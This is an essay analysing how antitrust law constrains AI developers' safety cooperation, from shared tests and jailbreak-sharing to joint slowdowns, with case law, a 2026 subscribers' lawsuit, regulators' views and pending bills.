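*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the pipes that protect electrical wires in buildings. The National Fire Protection Association writes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. Indian Head made plastic pipe and proposed that the code approve it. Steel-pipe makers, led by Allied Tube, recruited 230 people, including a sales director's wife, to join the association and vote against the proposal at its 1980 meeting. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

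The steel companies had broken none of the association's rules, and they argued that they were only trying to influence the law, which the Sherman Act generally permits. The Supreme Court rejected this defence and let a jury's award against Allied stand. The Court explained that a standards body can do valuable work if it relies on objective expert judgement and prevents members with a financial interest from biasing the result. Following the body's voting rules is therefore not enough to protect companies that pack a meeting with their own supporters.

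The other two cases are closer to AI because they concern how fast competitors develop a technology. In January 1969 the Justice Department accused General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association of conspiring since 1953 to hold back pollution controls. They had shared patents on the devices, which looked like ordinary cooperation. According to the complaint, they had also agreed not to install one device outside California until the 1963 models, although they could have installed it a year earlier. The companies settled that autumn without admitting guilt. The settlement barred them from agreeing on installation dates or exchanging confidential research on the devices.

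In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler on exhaust cleaning in diesel cars. These cars can clean their exhaust with a liquid called AdBlue, and a larger tank lets them use more of it between refills. The three companies had agreed on tank sizes and refill distances, and had assured each other that none of them would clean exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did accept the companies' work on a standard filler neck and on joint software for dosing the liquid.

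AI developers could point out that the carmakers agreed to make their products dirtier, while a pause would be meant to make AI safer. This distinction would probably help them with a jury, and it might persuade regulators not to sue. But in both cases competitors agreed to hold back a technology that customers might want sooner, and *Professional Engineers* suggests that a court shouldn't weigh the safety benefit against that harm.

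### Five possible agreements

The risk depends mainly on what the developers stop themselves from doing. The table runs from the safest agreement to the most dangerous.

| Agreement | What the developers exchange | Restraint on each developer | Helpful safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test method | Questions, harness, scoring rules | Almost none | Open membership, published procedures, appeals |
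| Exchange of vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, signs of attack, fixes | None, if each chooses its own response | No prices, plans or release dates |
| Common capability threshold | Definitions, anonymised test results | No release above the threshold without safeguards | Freedom to be stricter, published technical reasons |
| Joint minimum testing period | Test plans, perhaps submission dates | Later releases | Required tests instead of fixed days, confidential dates |
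| Joint slowdown | Training plans, computing budgets | Slower or less capable products | A law or government order |

Developers that share a test method can still build any model they like and release it at any time, as chipmakers that use the MLPerf benchmarks can with their chips. A shared method is more likely to cause legal trouble if it excludes a developer. For example, a test that works only over the internet would exclude a developer whose customers run its models on their own computers. The risk would grow if the developers using the test also agreed to deal only with companies that had passed it, because a court might treat that as a boycott.

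In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement on sharing information about cyber threats. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, the statement explained that properly designed exchanges were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. It covers technical material, such as an attack's signature or a way to block it, but not output, costs, customers or strategy. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange of jailbreaks fits this description well, as long as a warning contains the dangerous prompt and the fix but not the affected model's launch date.

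Companies that exchange sensitive data through a third party can still face antitrust claims. In July 2026 an appeals court revived a claim that Atlantic City casinos had fixed room rates by feeding private data into the same pricing software, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Another appeals court had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas the year before, so the law is unsettled. SAFA could face the same question if it collected every member's release date and shared the list with the other members.

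Developers also need to keep their responses to suspected misuse separate. Suppose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each see traffic suggesting that the same customer may be copying their models. They can compare technical evidence, and each can then decide for itself whether to close the account. If they agree that all three will close it, they risk a claim that they organised a boycott, and the customer may turn out to be an innocent start-up.

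A common capability threshold restricts what each developer may release, so the developers should make it a minimum standard. Anthropic, for example, should be free to add safeguards at a lower capability level and advertise the difference. An understanding that nobody would go beyond the minimum would closely resemble the German carmakers' agreement.

*Allied Tube* is also relevant here. Suppose the threshold requires every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model within an hour, which is impossible for open models. The rule may be sensible for the most dangerous abilities. But if three closed developers adopt it over the objection of the only open one, without publishing reasons, the open developer could plausibly complain that its rivals used the safety rule to exclude it.

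An agreement among developers to test every model for at least 60 days directly affects release dates. A developer that could test a model thoroughly in 25 days would have to make its customers wait another 35. The members could instead agree on a list of tests that each model must complete. This would still delay some releases, but each developer could shorten the delay by hiring more testers. If an independent laboratory needed 20 days for its tests, a 20-day wait would be easier to defend than an arbitrary period chosen by the competitors.

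Federal supervision could also help defend an agreement against antitrust claims. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court protected the exchange's fixed commissions from an antitrust claim because the Securities and Exchange Commission had the power to review them and had used it. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Court had let a dealer sue the exchange over a decision that no agency could review. SAFA's founders gave up political support, and possibly their best antitrust defence, when they went ahead without a federal overseer.

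If four developers agreed not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations for six months, they would have to share enough about their computing plans to check compliance, and their customers would probably wait longer for better models. Holland & Knight point out that a court could class the agreement as an output restriction and condemn it outright. A court might instead use the rule of reason, since judges reserve outright condemnation for familiar kinds of agreement and have never ruled on a pact to slow AI. But the developers would still need to show a benefit to competition. Preventing a pandemic would help people who aren't their customers, and under *Professional Engineers*, a court has no clear way to count that benefit.

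Government encouragement wouldn't exempt an agreement from competition law. Oil companies once argued that federal officials had known about and approved their efforts to raise petrol prices, but the Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal approval gave no immunity. White House officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves, but that didn't protect the companies from a lawsuit over the result.

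### The waiver request and the subscribers' lawsuit

Dario Amodei of Anthropic recognized that competition law could be an obstacle when he called for a slower pace of development in September 2026. He wanted the government to mediate discussions between developers, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. The two positions are compatible for measures that each company can adopt alone, such as embedded evaluators, but they conflict for anything that requires a promise from a rival.

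It is unclear how narrow the waiver would have been. A waiver for conversations would let the developers discuss a computing limit, but it might not protect an agreement to observe one. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

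Four subscribers to AI products sued on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of agreeing to slow down and so reducing the value of subscriptions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They want to represent subscribers across the country. They don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

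The subscribers first have to prove an agreement. They rely mostly on public statements in which Amodei's rivals supported the proposals in his essay. Approval of an essay is weak evidence of a deal unless the companies then acted together. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Competitors may generally lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition, so the statement probably wasn't an offence in itself.

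Proving harm may be just as hard. In another case, consumers claimed that Google's deals to make its search engine the default had held back innovation. The Legal 500 reports that a judge dismissed the claims because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would have been available without them. The AI subscribers may have to show that a better chatbot would have reached them sooner. Even a weak case can be expensive to defend, though. A signed SAFA contract would also give future plaintiffs much better evidence of an agreement.

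### Regulators' replies

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, was suspicious of AI companies that wanted both safety rules and an antitrust exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he told an audience in Washington. Expensive rules can keep new companies out of a market, and an exemption would let existing companies agree not to compete. Ferguson also questioned whether the companies sincerely wanted regulation, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

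Stanley Woodward, then in charge of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more encouraging. He thought existing law could accommodate safety work and said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". He also referred to the 2014 statement on cyber threats, and the department was reportedly considering similar guidance for AI.

Two senior antitrust officials from the Biden administration reached much the same conclusion as Ferguson and Woodward. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, wrote that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books", and that those laws could deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division, argued that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. He also thought AI firms could make safe products without coordinating.

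Kanter is probably right about joint tests and warnings, but his argument doesn't help developers that want to slow down together. Each developer may lawfully wait on its own, but that won't make it wait if it would lose customers.

*AI & Antitrust* (2026), a report by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, says that most of its panel of antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned of the long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought a standards organisation could handle safety within existing law. A third relied on *Professional Engineers* to argue that agencies shouldn't weigh safety against lost competition at all, because officials could then excuse a cartel for any popular cause. At least one would accept an exemption.

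Opposition also came from outside the agencies. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and some smaller technology companies feared a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for a waiver "a ruse". The largest developers' size is a good reason to limit a waiver, but it doesn't show that their worries about safety are false.

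An American waiver wouldn't bind the European Commission, which could still act against an agreement that affected European customers. The Commission's top antitrust enforcer said competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. An American official said at the same time that enforcers needed to hear more about the proposed collaborations before judging them.

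### Guidance and bills by December 2026

Developers have less official guidance than they did two years earlier. The Justice Department and the FTC published general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. Ferguson complained that this had left businesses "in the dark". The agencies began work on a replacement in February 2026 (Mondaq, *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*), took comments until 24 April (Mondaq, *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*), and were still working on the text in July (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Prompt*, 2026). There is no known final version.

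The old guidelines might not have helped the largest developers much anyway. Under them, the agencies wouldn't normally challenge a collaboration whose members had a combined market share of 20 per cent or less. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together almost certainly have more than that in frontier models.

A developer can ask the Justice Department or the FTC for advice on a specific plan. The Justice Department answers with a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to sue, and the FTC answers with an advisory opinion. No known letter or opinion addresses AI safety cooperation. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, objects that these reviews often take months, which is too slow for an urgent threat. That delay matters less for SAFA, whose founders have been discussing its rules since at least September.

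The Justice Department has published one piece of guidance on AI, which covers how prosecutors will judge a company's own controls over AI, including its monitoring and independent testing. The department set up a task force in October to coordinate its work on AI and announced it on 5 November, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force issued the guidance on 3 December. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) mentions nothing in it about agreements between competitors.

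The main bill is the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would let developers share information about security threats, such as foreign attempts to copy their models, and coordinate their responses. One senator and one representative from each party introduced it on 23 July (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026).

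The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists the bill's limits. The bill wouldn't protect price fixing, boycotts or market allocation. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, and they would bear the burden of proof. Google, which supports the bill, said it would also help companies collaborate on standards and benchmarks, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026). Congress would need to settle whether the bill covers this use, which is broader than blocking attackers.

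An earlier proposal may have gone further. In June, Bob Latta, one of the bill's sponsors, offered the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would have exempted exchanges of security information and exchanges made solely to coordinate strategies for reducing security risks "via delaying", a phrase that might have protected some joint delays. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. No exemption is known to be in force as of early December.

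Only an exemption passed by Congress would reliably stop a private lawsuit. Guidance describes an agency's plans, and a judge may find it persuasive, but subscribers can sue even if the Justice Department approves of an agreement. The legal analysis on Mondaq notes this risk and warns against equating guidance with exemptions. A letter could satisfy developers worried about Ferguson, but those worried about a $450 million class action have more reason to want a statute.

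### Law, uncertainty and self-interest

Competition law prevents some agreements that might be useful. A joint slowdown is probably illegal without a new law, and a fixed testing period is legally risky. These are also the agreements for which developers most need each other's promises. Such promises are harder to enforce as well, because courts generally won't enforce a promise that breaks antitrust law. If SAFA fined a member $300 million for an early release, the member could refuse to pay and argue that the contract was an illegal restraint of trade.

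Uncertainty about antitrust law seems to be a bigger obstacle to sharing warnings about threats than the law itself. Just Security blames antitrust fears for the lack of a coordinated response to the copying of American models. In June, the Frontier Model Forum's director asked Congress for clearer rules on the same subject. Both deserve some weight, but the Forum has an interest in more legal protection for its members, who were already exchanging jailbreaks without it. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller thinks developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

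Self-interest explains more of the failures in low-risk cooperation than antitrust law does. Antitrust law doesn't stop a developer from giving an independent evaluator early access to a model, publishing its safety tests or stating exactly under what conditions it would delay a release. Developers have often declined to do these things, and an antitrust exemption wouldn't give them a new reason to start. It also wouldn't change the profit from launching first, though it could make a penalty for doing so enforceable.

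SAFA's founders could find out how much competition law limits their cooperation by sending the Justice Department a draft contract for joint testing. The request could be awkward, because the department normally publishes both the proposal and its reply, and an unfavourable answer would help anyone who later sued. But Congress could use a specific objection to identify which exemption the developers need. If the department approved the contract and the companies still didn't sign it, legal concerns would no longer be the main explanation.
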